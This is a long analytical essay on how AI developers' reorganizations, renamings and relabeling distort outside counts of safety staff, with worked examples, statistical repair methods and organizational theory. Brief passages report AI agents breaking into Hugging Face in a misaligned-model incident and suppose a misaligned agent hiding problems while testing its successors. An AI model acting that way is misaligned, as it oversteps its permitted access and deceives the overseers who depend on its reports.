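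The document has a wider scope, and the stated reason is convincing because it maps its contents onto the laws. But some of the change is only relabeling, since the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of "critical" nearly word for word.

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's safety commitments in 2026 as harmful manipulation, but in a weaker form. In 2023 OpenAI had defined four levels of persuasive ability for its tests. In 2026 it set no levels for harmful manipulation, called its approach "exploratory", and preferred to monitor products after release. Staff who investigate influence operations on ChatGPT could meet most of the new commitment through their existing work.

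### From release to training

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards (monitoring, alignment and security) and promises to revise the framework so that these safeguards cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the framework the company's "main security document", though OpenAI had always presented it as safety policy. The distinction between safety and security was fading by then, because the Hugging Face incident involved both a misaligned model and a break-in.

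In 2023, OpenAI already ruled out further development of a model whose risk stayed critical after safeguards. In 2026, it widened its safety rules to cover more ordinary training. Before the break-in, the company monitored only some of the training and testing in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such work with its most capable models.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those aviation and nuclear engineers write. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public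 release. It had apparently not yet published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, so its practice had moved ahead of its main policy. With Superalignment, by contrast, OpenAI had promised more than it delivered.

### Safeguards at Anthropic

Internet companies usually call the staff who write and enforce their usage rules "trust and safety". Anthropic did too before it switched to "safeguards". According to Anthropic, its Safeguards team designs the Usage Policy, which covers subjects such as child safety and election integrity. The team also builds the systems that detect violations. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

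The *Safeguards* section of Anthropic's help pages covers law enforcement requests, age checks and appeals against warnings. The person hired for an advertised role, *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, would begin with child safety enforcement. Nearly all of this would be familiar to someone who had worked in trust and safety at a social media company, so the change is mainly in the name rather than the scope.

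Research is the exception. After releasing a defense against jailbreaks called Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic announced a ten-person Safeguards Research Team. It studied topics including automated red teaming and ways to monitor models for misalignment as well as misuse. Trust and safety departments don't normally look for misaligned models, so the new name covers somewhat more work than the old one. Having a research team with this name also makes "safeguards" ambiguous. When Anthropic listed the word in answer to the Future of Life Institute's question about technical safety research, it could have meant these ten researchers or the whole organization, including the analysts who ban accounts.

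In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "safeguards" has a narrower meaning than in the name of the company's Safeguards team. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 as a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks, and describes its central idea as safeguards in proportion to those risks. Some of the Safeguards team's work, such as closing romance scammers' accounts, has little to do with the policy. A count of people who carry out the policy would leave out many of the team's analysts and might include security engineers from other teams.

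### "Responsibility" and "security" at Google and Meta

Meta's counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework is called the Frontier AI Framework, without the word "safety", but the titles are a poor guide to what the companies consider dangerous. OpenAI said Meta's document helped shape OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, so OpenAI and Meta were evidently asking similar questions.

At Google, the meaning of "responsibility" seems to have broadened. In 2021 it mainly meant work on bias and other social harms, but by 2026 it also covered the weapons risks that OpenAI would put under preparedness. Different teams may be behind the two uses, though, in which case the meaning has broadened without any team taking on new responsibilities.

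Meta's Responsible AI team never had such a broad remit, and its work narrowed toward legal compliance while its name stayed the same. It is less clear whether Meta still treats security as part of safety. The company included a security team in its July 2026 answer to the Future of Life Institute, but in October its spokesman didn't mention security when he described the focus of Superintelligence Labs. He might have thought safety included it, so these two short statements don't establish a narrower definition.

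### When new wording changes a headcount

Suppose four people at OpenAI tested models for persuasion in early 2025. A researcher who counted everyone working on a risk in the Preparedness Framework would stop counting all four that April, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, even if they kept doing the same tests. A researcher with a fixed list of risks that included persuasion would still count them. If OpenAI then moved the four to biological testing, the first researcher would count them again and report the original total, although nobody was testing for persuasion anymore.

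Removing "safely" from OpenAI's mission would change hardly any counts of safety staff. It would affect a count that included the Mission Alignment team only because the mission it promoted mentioned safety. Anthropic's new team name would affect a search of job titles for "trust and safety", but not a count based on what people do.

New wording is more likely to change the work when it gives somebody a duty. The duties can differ even between risks with the same label. All *Preparedness Framework* categories have a "high" level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that high self-improvement capability requires only security controls, while high cyber capability also requires safeguards against misuse. High cyber capability therefore creates work for people who build classifiers as well as for security staff.

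Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, the system pages the safety, security and research teams after the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If each team kept one person on call at all hours, the three would cover 504 hours a week, equal to 12.6 full-time jobs. The real effort would be much smaller if alerts were rare and people could do other work while they waited. Either way, a third of the shifts would go to the research team, whose members would not appear in a unit count or a role count.

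## What a reorganization does to a safety headcount

The reorganizations at Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic affect a unit count of safety staff in very different ways. The last column of this table assumes that dispersed staff joined teams that were not safety units.

| Case | Kind of change | People known to have moved | Old and new reporting line | Likely effect on a unit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
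| Meta, Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Dispersed | About two dozen, most of whom stayed at Meta | Its own head; product and issue-specific teams | Down by about 24 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | Mostly dispersed, the rest laid off | Unknown, plus about 7 laid off | AI organization; product, user research and design teams | Down by about 30 from its 2020 peak |
| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Dispersed | About 25 | Social Impact; generative AI and AI infrastructure | Down by about 25 |
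| Google, RESIN, January 2024 | Split | About 27 of 30 | Compliance office; Trust and Safety | Down by about 27, or none if Trust and Safety counts |
| Google, Responsible AI, April 2024 | Moved to another division | Unknown | Google Research; DeepMind | Up at DeepMind, none for Google |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Dispersed | About 25, after 2 leaders resigned | Sutskever and Leike; other research managers | Down by about 27 |
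| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Dispersed | Unknown | Brundage; several teams | Down by an unknown number |
| OpenAI, Model Behavior, August 2025 | Moved under Post-Training | About 14 | Its own leader; head of Post-Training | Down by about 14, or none if it had already left alignment |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Dispersed | 7 | Achiam, who answered to Altman; other teams | Down by 7, or none if it never counted |
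| OpenAI, Safety Systems, July 2026 | Moved under a research executive | Unknown | Probably the chief research officer; Glaese, who answers to him | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 | Disputed | Unknown | Its own head; research leaders under the head of safety | Down by the whole team, or none |
| Google, AI responsibility, September 2026 (planned) | Moved to another division | About 90 | DeepMind; global affairs | Down by about 90 at DeepMind, none for Google |
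| Anthropic, product engineers, from April 2026 | Temporary change of work | About 150 | Unclear | Up by anything from 0 to 150 |
| Anthropic, technical staff, late 2026 | Change of work | Dozens, and more than 100 others | Unclear | Up by anything from 0 to the full number |

Most of the staff who moved stayed with the same employer. Meta, Google and OpenAI broke up five teams of known size, which had roughly 100 people in total. The only layoff in the table cut about seven jobs. Counting teams could make both groups look like losses.

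The safety staff's new managers usually had a model or a product to finish, and the companies mostly said they moved the staff to bring them closer to that work. Google's global affairs division is the exception.

A safety team is easier for outsiders to trace after a reorganization if it stays together. Google planned to move 90 people to global affairs, so an outsider can look for them there. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that for the 25 people left in Superalignment, because the company didn't say which teams they joined. Anthropic's transfers differ from both cases because the engineers took on new work.

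### Separating hiring from reclassification

A change in any count of safety staff has three parts:

change in count = net hiring within the old perimeter − staff reclassified out + staff reclassified in

The old perimeter is the set of teams or jobs included in the first count. Net hiring is the number of people who started those jobs minus the number who left them, so it also covers a product engineer who transfers into safety work. The other two terms cover people who leave or enter the count only because the company moved or relabeled them. For Superalignment, the two resignations make net hiring −2, and OpenAI reclassified about 25 people out, so the total change is about −2 − 25 + 0 = −27.

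The terms can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose a developer grows from 1,000 employees to 1,500 in a year. It disperses its preparedness and model behavior staff among research and product teams, and it moves security, which it had never counted as safety, into the safety department:

| Staff | Year 1 | Year 2 | Where they work in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40 | 50 | Safety department |
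| Preparedness | 20 | 18 | Dispersed |
| Model behavior | 15 | 20 | Dispersed |
| Misuse prevention | 45 | 60 | Safety department |
| Security | 60 | 80 | Safety department, for the first time |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 1,500 | |

The unit's headcount rises from 120, which excludes security, to 190, which covers alignment, misuse prevention and security. Under the old definition, which excludes security but still counts staff who were moved to other teams, the total rises from 120 to 148, so net hiring was 28. The company also reclassified 38 people out of the unit and 80 into it, which brings the unit's reported growth to 70 (28 − 38 + 80).

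The developer could truthfully announce that its safety department had grown by 58%, faster than the company as a whole. If it had not moved security into the department, the same hiring and dispersal would have cut the unit count from 120 to 110 instead of raising it by 70. There were also two fewer preparedness staff at the end of the year. The department's total does not show this loss, and the unit count no longer includes any preparedness staff.

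How much of the change counts as hiring depends on when the staff moved. The calculation uses year 2 team sizes, as if the reorganization happened on the last day of the year. If it happened on the first day, the company moved 35 people out of the safety count and 60 into it, then added 45 to the teams it now counts as safety (10 in alignment, 15 in misuse prevention and 20 in security). The total is still +70, but hiring is 45 instead of 28 because the new security staff count as safety hires. Both versions are correct, but a comparison of two companies would be misleading if it used a different version for each.

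Following the dispersed staff still treats each of them as a full safety worker. Suppose that in year 2 the model behavior staff spend 40% of their time on safety and the preparedness staff 50%, while the alignment and misuse staff still spend all of theirs. The 38 dispersed people then do the work of 17 (8 and 9), and the effort count is 50 + 60 + 17 = 127. If everyone on the old perimeter worked full time on safety in year 1, the three measures compare like this:

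| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit count | 120 (12% of staff) | 190 (12.7%) | 58% |
| People on the old perimeter | 120 (12%) | 148 (9.9%) | 23% |
| Effort on the old perimeter | 120 (12%) | 127 (8.5%) | 6% |

The 40% and 50% are guesses, as they would be for most real companies. At 80% for both groups, effort would come to about 140 full-time workers. But even if the dispersed staff spent all their time on safety, the share would still fall from 12% to 9.9%.

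The share falls because the rest of the company grows, and real developers have planned to grow even faster than this one. The technology analyst Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. At that pace, safety staff would make up a smaller share of the company even if their number rose by 50%.

### Outside estimates that start from teams

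Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the whole AI safety field, including universities and nonprofits as well as companies. His 2022 estimate was about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 100 in other work, such as governance. His September 2025 estimate was about 600 and 500. For each organization he lists, he looks at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and research, then makes what he describes as an intuitive guess.

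For technical work in 2025, he put the headcount at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and five for Meta's superintelligence safety group. He looked for teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that he could be missing many people who do such work some of the time. Renaming a team would probably change his count little, because he also goes by what people publish. Dispersing a team could remove its members from the count, because they would no longer belong to a full-time safety team.

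Dispersing a safety team would also change McAleese's figures for past years. His model assigns an organization's current staff number to every year since its founding, so it counts 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI in each year from 2016 to 2025, including early 2024, when Superalignment alone had more than two dozen. It counts 30 at DeepMind from 2010 on, six years before DeepMind had an AGI safety team. If McAleese lowered OpenAI's number from 15 to five after a reorganization, his total for 2016 would also fall by ten, and his chart would show no drop in the year of the reorganization.

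McAleese has agreed that his totals for the early years are too high. His previous edition assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily. When he changed that assumption and added more organizations, his estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. Some of the apparent doubling since 2022 may also come from a more thorough search. Individual entries can be far off too. He listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, where a member estimated 18. Such errors matter less in a total of 600 than in a figure for one company, so his estimates are better evidence of the field's rough size than of what happened to a team at OpenAI.

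Asking companies directly should be more accurate, but only Z.ai gave a number for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index includes no answer from Google DeepMind to the question about safety teams. Under the survey's rules, a renamed team still counts as long as the company lists it. But companies have to count people by primary team, so a researcher reassigned when her team is broken up drops out of the count unless her new team also focuses on safety research, even if she still does safety research full time.

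The answers can also go out of date almost immediately. OpenAI told the institute that Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems and Mia Glaese led Alignment. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and published in July. That same month, Heidecke told staff he was leaving and OpenAI put Safety Systems under Glaese. A reader could easily mistake the published answer for the new structure. This doesn't directly affect OpenAI's grade, because none of the index's 37 indicators is a headcount.

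### Outside estimates that start from people

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reported a count of safety staff by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up at most 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

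Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff that included people working on security and users' mental health. It also looked for safety staff among people with vague titles like "member of technical staff", and it counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Some of these fellows and bounty participants may not be among the 11,000 employees, which would make the percentage too high. But the search could have missed people whose profiles include little about their work, and Mint acknowledged that it probably missed some staff.

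Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure of six months earlier. Anthropic was growing quickly, but much of the gap probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff. Anthropic said that even 119 was much too low because safety was "not siloed into one function". This objection is reasonable, since the more widely a company spreads its safety staff, the more of them a search like this will miss. But only Anthropic could provide an accurate count, and it chose not to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low without offering better ones.

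The figure of 119 is a rough baseline for Anthropic's later transfers. If "dozens" means 36 people, the groups Mathur described would more than double it. A new search of LinkedIn profiles might find few of these people, though, because an engineer who joins a security project but keeps her old title has little reason to update her profile.

Profiles can also lag behind permanent moves. A tester from a dispersed preparedness team might leave "Preparedness" on her profile for a year, or change it to "member of technical staff" the same week. If half of the invented developer's 38 dispersed staff keep a safety title, and a search misses only the other half, it would find 180 people in year 1 and 209 in year 2 with security included in both years, a 16% increase. The wide perimeter avoids the sudden jump when security joins the safety department, but the search still misses 19 people who may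 be doing the same work as before.

Job postings are easier to collect but are a weaker measure of existing staff. Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single listing could lead to ten hires or none. In postings, a renamed team may look like a new one. A dispersed team stops advertising under its own name, even if the product teams that took its members are hiring for the same work.

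A headcount based on author lists avoids the problem of team names. An outsider could take the 80 safety papers that Delaney and Guest collected from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, list every author employed by one of the three companies, and remove the duplicates. This count would cover only published research, so it would leave out most people who run misuse filters or write content policy. It would also count the lead author of five papers the same as an engineer who helped with the code for one.

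An author count changes only some time after a safety team is dispersed, and the change is hard to interpret. The count could fall because the company has become stricter about what it publishes, or rise because the researchers start writing papers with their new colleagues. Interpreting it therefore requires several years of papers from before and after a reorganization, and developers have rarely gone that long without reorganizing their safety teams.

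Employees and former employees can keep track of people whom all these methods miss. Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 included people on any team. McAleese's figure of 15 a year later is close, perhaps because both men left out most work on the safety of current products. But insiders seldom repeat their counts, and they know some parts of a company much better than others. They also have to decide whom to include, and the Google employee thought any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible for the AGI safety team. At the invented developer, an insider who kept track of all 38 dispersed colleagues could report 148 safety staff in year 2. If she counted only people who spent more than half their time on safety, and each of the 38 spent their group's average share of time on it, she would report 110.

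## Repairing a series broken by reorganization

The invented developer's safety department had 120 people in year 1 and 190 in year 2, but the two figures cover different teams. Statisticians call this a series break, a point after which a statistic no longer measures the same thing. Government agencies cause these breaks whenever they revise their lists of industries and occupations, and they have standard ways to repair them. Most of these repairs need records that an agency has but an outsider counting a company's safety staff does not.

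### How statistical agencies handle a break

The easiest step is to disclose the break. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to statistics on research and development (R&D), advises national agencies to openly identify any break caused by new definitions, classifications or survey methods and, where possible, to estimate its size or link the new figures to the old ones. The invented developer could do this in one sentence, by stating that its year 1 count would have been 145 people under the new definition instead of 120. Readers would then know that the change in definition alone had added 21% to the count.

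The US Bureau of Labor Statistics went further after its household survey switched to new lists of industries and occupations in January 2003. The Bureau's *Historical CPS employment for 1983‐99 on the 2002 Census industry and occupational classifications* called the switch a "complete break in comparability". But the Bureau had survey data for 2000 to 2002 coded under both the old and new lists, so it calculated what percentage of each old category belonged in each new one. For example, 92% of workers in the old construction category belonged in the new one, and the rest belonged in other industries. The Bureau then used these percentages to convert the figures for 1983 to 1999 to the new lists.

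A table that matches old categories to new ones is called a concordance. The invented developer could make one by classifying every employee in year 2 under both definitions of safety:

| | Safety under the new definition | Other under the new definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety under the old definition | 110 | 38 | 148 |
| Other under the old definition | 80 | 1,272 | 1,352 |
| Total | 190 | 1,310 | 1,500 |

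About 74% of the people in the old safety category are also in the new one, as are 5.9% of everyone else. In year 1 the company had 120 safety staff under the old definition and 880 other employees. Applying the percentages gives 89 + 52 = 141 safety staff under the new definition. The true figure is 145. The estimate is low because the teams made up different shares of the company in year 1. Security, for instance, was 6.8% of the other employees, not 5.9%.

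The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns about the same problem, noting that the job market of 2000 to 2002 may not have resembled that of the 1980s. In *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*, it adds that converted figures show a general trend but probably won't support precise comparisons between two points in time. But people who count safety staff usually want to compare the numbers just before and just after a reorganization.

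The agency doesn't always recalculate. When it adopted a new list of occupations in 2011, it left the earlier figures alone and told users that they were not strictly comparable with the new ones. The new list changed what many occupations covered, sometimes without changing their titles. In 2014, a new list of industries changed several titles without changing what they covered. Anyone who looked only at titles would have missed some real breaks and found some false ones. Tracking safety teams by name can easily lead to the same mistakes.

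European agencies call recalculating earlier years backcasting. According to Eurostat's *Backcasting*, their methods require business registers with both old and new codes for at least one year. A European Union regulation on the latest change of industry codes therefore calls for reporting under both versions for 2025, and for some monthly and quarterly statistics in 2026 and 2027 too. Microsoft published no such overlap with its 2023 and 2024 responsible-AI totals.

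### Four repairs for the invented developer

The true number of people on the developer's old perimeter, which excludes security but includes the staff it later dispersed, rose from 120 to 148. Four methods give these results:

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broad perimeter | 180 | 228 | +27% |
| Ratio splice | 120 | About 157 | +31% |
| Bounds | 120 | 110 to 148 | −8% to +23% |
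| Following individuals | 120 | 148, if the records are complete | +23% |

A fixed broad perimeter includes every team that belonged to the safety department in either year, which here means all five. Moving people between these teams can't change the total. The count rises by 27%, while safety's share of the company falls from 18% to 15.2%. The main drawback is that security makes up about a third of the total, so the total is less useful for tracking alignment or preparedness. The counter also still has to find the 38 people who now work in research and product teams. If the company moves another group into safety in year 3, such as its fraud investigators, the counter will have to widen the perimeter and recalculate both earlier years.

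A ratio splice uses a year with counts under both definitions. In year 1 there were 120 people under the old definition and 145 under the new one, so the old figure was about 83% of the new one. Applying that ratio to the 190 people counted under the new definition in year 2 gives an old-definition estimate of about 157, which is nine too many.

The splice assumes that the old and new perimeters grew at the same rate, but the old one grew by 23% and the new one by 31%. Security, which only the new perimeter includes, grew by a third, while the dispersed teams, which only the old one includes, grew by 9%. Most of the error would remain if the counter left out security and used only the alignment and misuse staff, who went from 85 to 110, because the splice would still give about 155.

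*Producing historical time series for STS-statistics in NACE Rev.2* (2009), a paper on European business statistics, also finds that simple methods give reasonable approximations, but that the results are worse when a category mixes different kinds of business. A safety department that includes both alignment researchers and security engineers is a similarly mixed category.

Errors also build up if a company reorganizes often. The year 2 estimate is 6% too high, and a second splice with the same error would leave the series almost 13% too high. OECD (2022) urges countries that revise their business R&D statistics to do so thoroughly and keep breaks to a minimum. OpenAI, by contrast, changed the structure of its safety teams twice in July 2026.

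Bounds require fewer assumptions. The counter knows that 110 people still work in alignment and misuse prevention, but doesn't know how many of the 38 dispersed staff still work on safety. The total is therefore between 110, a fall of 8%, and 148, a rise of 23%. It has risen if at least 11 of the 38 still do safety work. Safety's share of the company fell in either case, from 12% to between 7.3% and 9.9% of 1,500 employees.

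The last method is to list the safety staff by name and check where each person works after the reorganization. A researcher with a list from year 1 would find at most 33 of the 38 dispersed staff, because the model behavior team grew from 15 to 20 people before the company dispersed it. If she updated the list until the day of the reorganization, she could find all 38 and work out how many people the company had hired, lost and moved.

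However, her list would not show how much time the 38 still spend on safety. An outsider could ask some of them, but people who care about safety may overestimate how much safety work they still do, and those who have stopped may not answer.

### What firms do when a label pays

All four repairs treat the reorganization as unrelated to the count. But a company that benefits from a high count may choose categories that raise it. Taxation provides good evidence of this, because governments give companies tax breaks for research spending and keep detailed records.

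*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a program that lowered a firm's profit tax rate to 15% if it spent enough on R&D and met some other conditions. From 2008 the normal rate was 25%. Small firms had to spend 6% of their sales on R&D, medium firms 4% and large firms 3%. The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profit, so a firm just below its threshold could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more R&D.

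Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which had paid low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster only after a reform removed that advantage. Chen and colleagues estimated what firms would have reported without the program by fitting a curve to the firms too far from a threshold to respond. Among firms near enough to respond, reported R&D in 2011 was higher than this estimate by about 10% at small firms, 17% at medium ones and 25% at large ones.

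To test whether the increase in reported R&D was real research, Chen and colleagues looked at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese firms record R&D as an administrative expense, along with costs such as business travel and office equipment. At the thresholds, the other administrative expenses suddenly dropped. At large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Using a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabeling other costs, the researchers estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2% of all reported R&D, not 24.2% of the increase.

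Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the drop also has innocent explanations. A firm may have moved money from administration into research, or started recording research it had previously overlooked. AI developers could make the same defense. A developer that adds 80 security engineers to its safety count may be inflating the number or correcting an old omission.

Safety, like R&D, has a vague boundary, and the company decides what falls inside it. The Chinese study found no sign that firms misreported their sales, which the tax office could check against invoices from other businesses. An AI developer's total workforce is similarly hard to misreport because payroll and tax records would show it, but no outside record shows which employees work on safety.

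The rewards differ, however. The Chinese firms could cut their tax rate by ten percentage points, while AI developers mostly gain a better reputation, which doesn't jump when they pass a particular number. OpenAI and Meta also did the opposite of what the tax study would predict when they dispersed teams they could have kept under a safety label, even though this made their safety staff look smaller. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a quarter of a developer's reported safety staff are relabeled.

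The study is more useful as a warning about future rules. Suppose a law favored developers whose safety staff made up at least 15% of their employees. The invented developer, with 190 out of 1,500, would be 35 short. It could hire more safety staff, or it could call its 38 dispersed employees safety staff again and reach 228, or 15.2%, without changing anyone's work. Inspectors could look for this as Chen and colleagues did, by checking whether other departments shrank when the safety department grew. They would also have few companies to inspect. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold can work better than a general tax credit where relabeling is common, partly because authorities can concentrate on fewer firms.

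### What companies would have to disclose

A developer could make its count of safety staff repairable without naming any employees. It would need to list the teams and types of job in the count, give the total for one date under both the old and new definitions, and report how many people it had moved in and out. It would also need to estimate how much time people outside its safety teams spend on safety.

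The invented developer could fit most of this into a short statement. It would report that its safety department has 190 of the company's 1,500 employees. The count would be 148 under last year's definition, because the company has moved 80 security staff into the department and 38 other people out to research and product teams, where they spend just under half their time on safety. With the previous year's figures, readers could then calculate net hiring (28), the effort count (127) and the change in safety's share of the company.

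A company could reasonably object that subtraction here reveals the exact size of its security team, which could interest an attacker. Eurostat recognizes a similar risk when agencies publish the same statistics under two classifications. A developer could round the numbers or give ranges, which would still be far more informative than a single total.

European rules come closest to requiring such a statement. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires companies that sign it to give the people responsible for managing severe risks "appropriate resources", including staff, money, access to information and computing power. The company's management body must oversee how it allocates them. The code sets no minimum number of staff and doesn't tell companies how to count them.

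Signatories must also send the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, a report on each model that describes the resources the company gave its internal model evaluation teams. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For a company's most capable models, it also normally gets an update every six months with a record of what changed and why. An official could compare these updates and ask why an evaluation team had become smaller. But evaluators are only part of safety staff, so at the invented developer the reports might cover little more than the 18 people in preparedness.

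The public is entitled to much less. Companies publish a summary of the report only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to describe the staff. Developers can also comply with the EU's AI Act in another way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how much detail it will demand.

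In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report how many people they employ and to describe any workforce measures they focus on in running the business, if these are material to understanding it. Companies choose the measures, and the rule has no category for AI safety. A company that reports a safety headcount can therefore change the definition the next year, although a misleading figure could expose it to lawsuits. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus gave its total workforce but no figure for safety staff.

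### AI agents and scarce compute

Even a perfectly repaired headcount could be a poor measure of safety work if AI agents do some of that work. By September 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the average engineer's daily code output was 45 times the 2024 level, according to prospectus figures in Mint. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of its safety research Claude does, but safety researchers also write a lot of code.

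They don't do 45 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, reading results and persuading colleagues to act on them. If only the coding becomes 45 times faster, her output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 45) ≈ 1.6

At that rate, the 127 full-time workers in the invented developer's effort count would do as much work in year 2 as about 209 people without agents. If nobody had agents in year 1, safety work would have grown by 74% rather than 6%. But the staff who make models more capable have the same agents. If they spend 60% of their time on code, their output per person rises to about 2.4 times what it would be without them. Safety work would then fall by about a third relative to theirs, even if neither headcount changed.

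Agents could also leave the remaining people with more to check, a problem Anthropic already had with its training environments. A headcount would not show that each reviewer had less time per warning. The reviewers' judgment matters even more if agents help test their own successors, since a misaligned agent might hide a problem. It would therefore still be useful to count the people who can recognize a bad result and object to a release, even if agents wrote all the code.

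When compute is the scarce input, hiring more people may achieve little. For example, if 25 researchers could each run two large experiments a month but had enough compute for only 20 in total, hiring ten more people would not raise that total, while doubling the compute would raise it to 40. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have been short of compute. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was short of people in early 2025, so headcount would have been a better guide there.

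Agents make staff and compute harder to separate because they run on compute. If a developer replaces ten testers with agents, its headcount falls by ten and its compute use rises, but the amount of testing could rise or fall. The EU code sensibly lists both resources, but compute figures can have series breaks too. OpenAI's 2023 pledge and its 2026 shift of compute to safety covered different work, so comparing their percentages would repeat the mistake of comparing 120 people with 190.

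## Why firms absorb oversight teams

Even an accurate count of safety staff wouldn't show why a company broke up their team. Companies usually say they wanted safety staff to work more closely with the people who build the products, while some critics suspect the team was mostly for show. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied organizations with departments that are mostly for show, starting with schools.

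### Structures that earn trust

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that modern organizations adopt many formal departments, programs and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a well-run organization. This added to the usual explanation that such structures coordinate work efficiently. Organizations with the expected departments get money and trust more easily, and those without them can look negligent. In one of the paper's examples, companies needed safety rules, safety departments and No Smoking signs once society expected them to care about safety, whether or not anyone enforced the signs.

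Such structures often fit the daily work badly, and close inspection would reveal this. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations therefore separate the structure from the work, which they called decoupling. Organizations do this by leaving the work to professionals, keeping goals vague and avoiding measuring results. Hospitals, for example, tried to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders go along with this by accepting titles and credentials instead of checking the work. A safety department with respected researchers, a broad goal and no record of the launches it had changed would fit this description.

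Meyer and Rowan didn't think decoupling was fraud. In their account, the staff of a decoupled organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They took no position on whether such organizations are less effective overall.

Their theory explains why a company might create a symbolic safety team better than why it would close one. Closing a team that earns trust and rarely gets in the way seems pointless. A defender of the theory could answer that the company no longer needs the team once something else, such as a published safety framework, earns the same trust. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it closed its Superalignment team. A team also stops earning trust for the company if its members tell the public that the company ignores them.

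Lauren Edelman applied similar reasoning to employment law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). In *Organizations and Law*, the podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes her argument that the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure their own compliance. If most employers respond by appointing an equal opportunity officer, and courts come to accept this as evidence of fairness, the employers have helped set the standard that courts apply to them. AI companies could similarly help define the "appropriate resources" that the EU's code of practice requires.

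Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. One is a gap between policy and practice, as when a company promises to test every model but skips some. The other is a gap between means and ends, as when it tests every model but the tests do little to prevent harm. They argued that the second kind has become more common because outsiders now demand more transparency, so a company that breaks its own policy risks looking dishonest. This second kind is most likely where results are hard to measure, as they are in much safety work.

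OpenAI reportedly promised Superalignment compute that it didn't provide, which is a gap of the first kind. Microsoft's published review totals are evidence against such a gap at Microsoft, but they can't rule out one of the second kind.

### Buybacks that never happened

Most early research on decoupling consisted of case studies, which can't easily show when decoupling is more or less likely. Share buybacks allowed a larger test. In the late 1980s, investors wanted managers to return spare cash instead of spending it on expansion or perks. A company can do this by buying its own shares from investors. But a board can approve and announce a plan to buy a million shares and then buy none, so the gap between policy and practice is easy to calculate.

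Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies between 1985 and 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In a given year, they bought on average only 9% of the shares their plans allowed.

Westphal and Zajac expected the gap to be wider where the chief executive had more power over the board, because buybacks reduce the cash that executives control. They combined four measures of this power into an index:

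- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned

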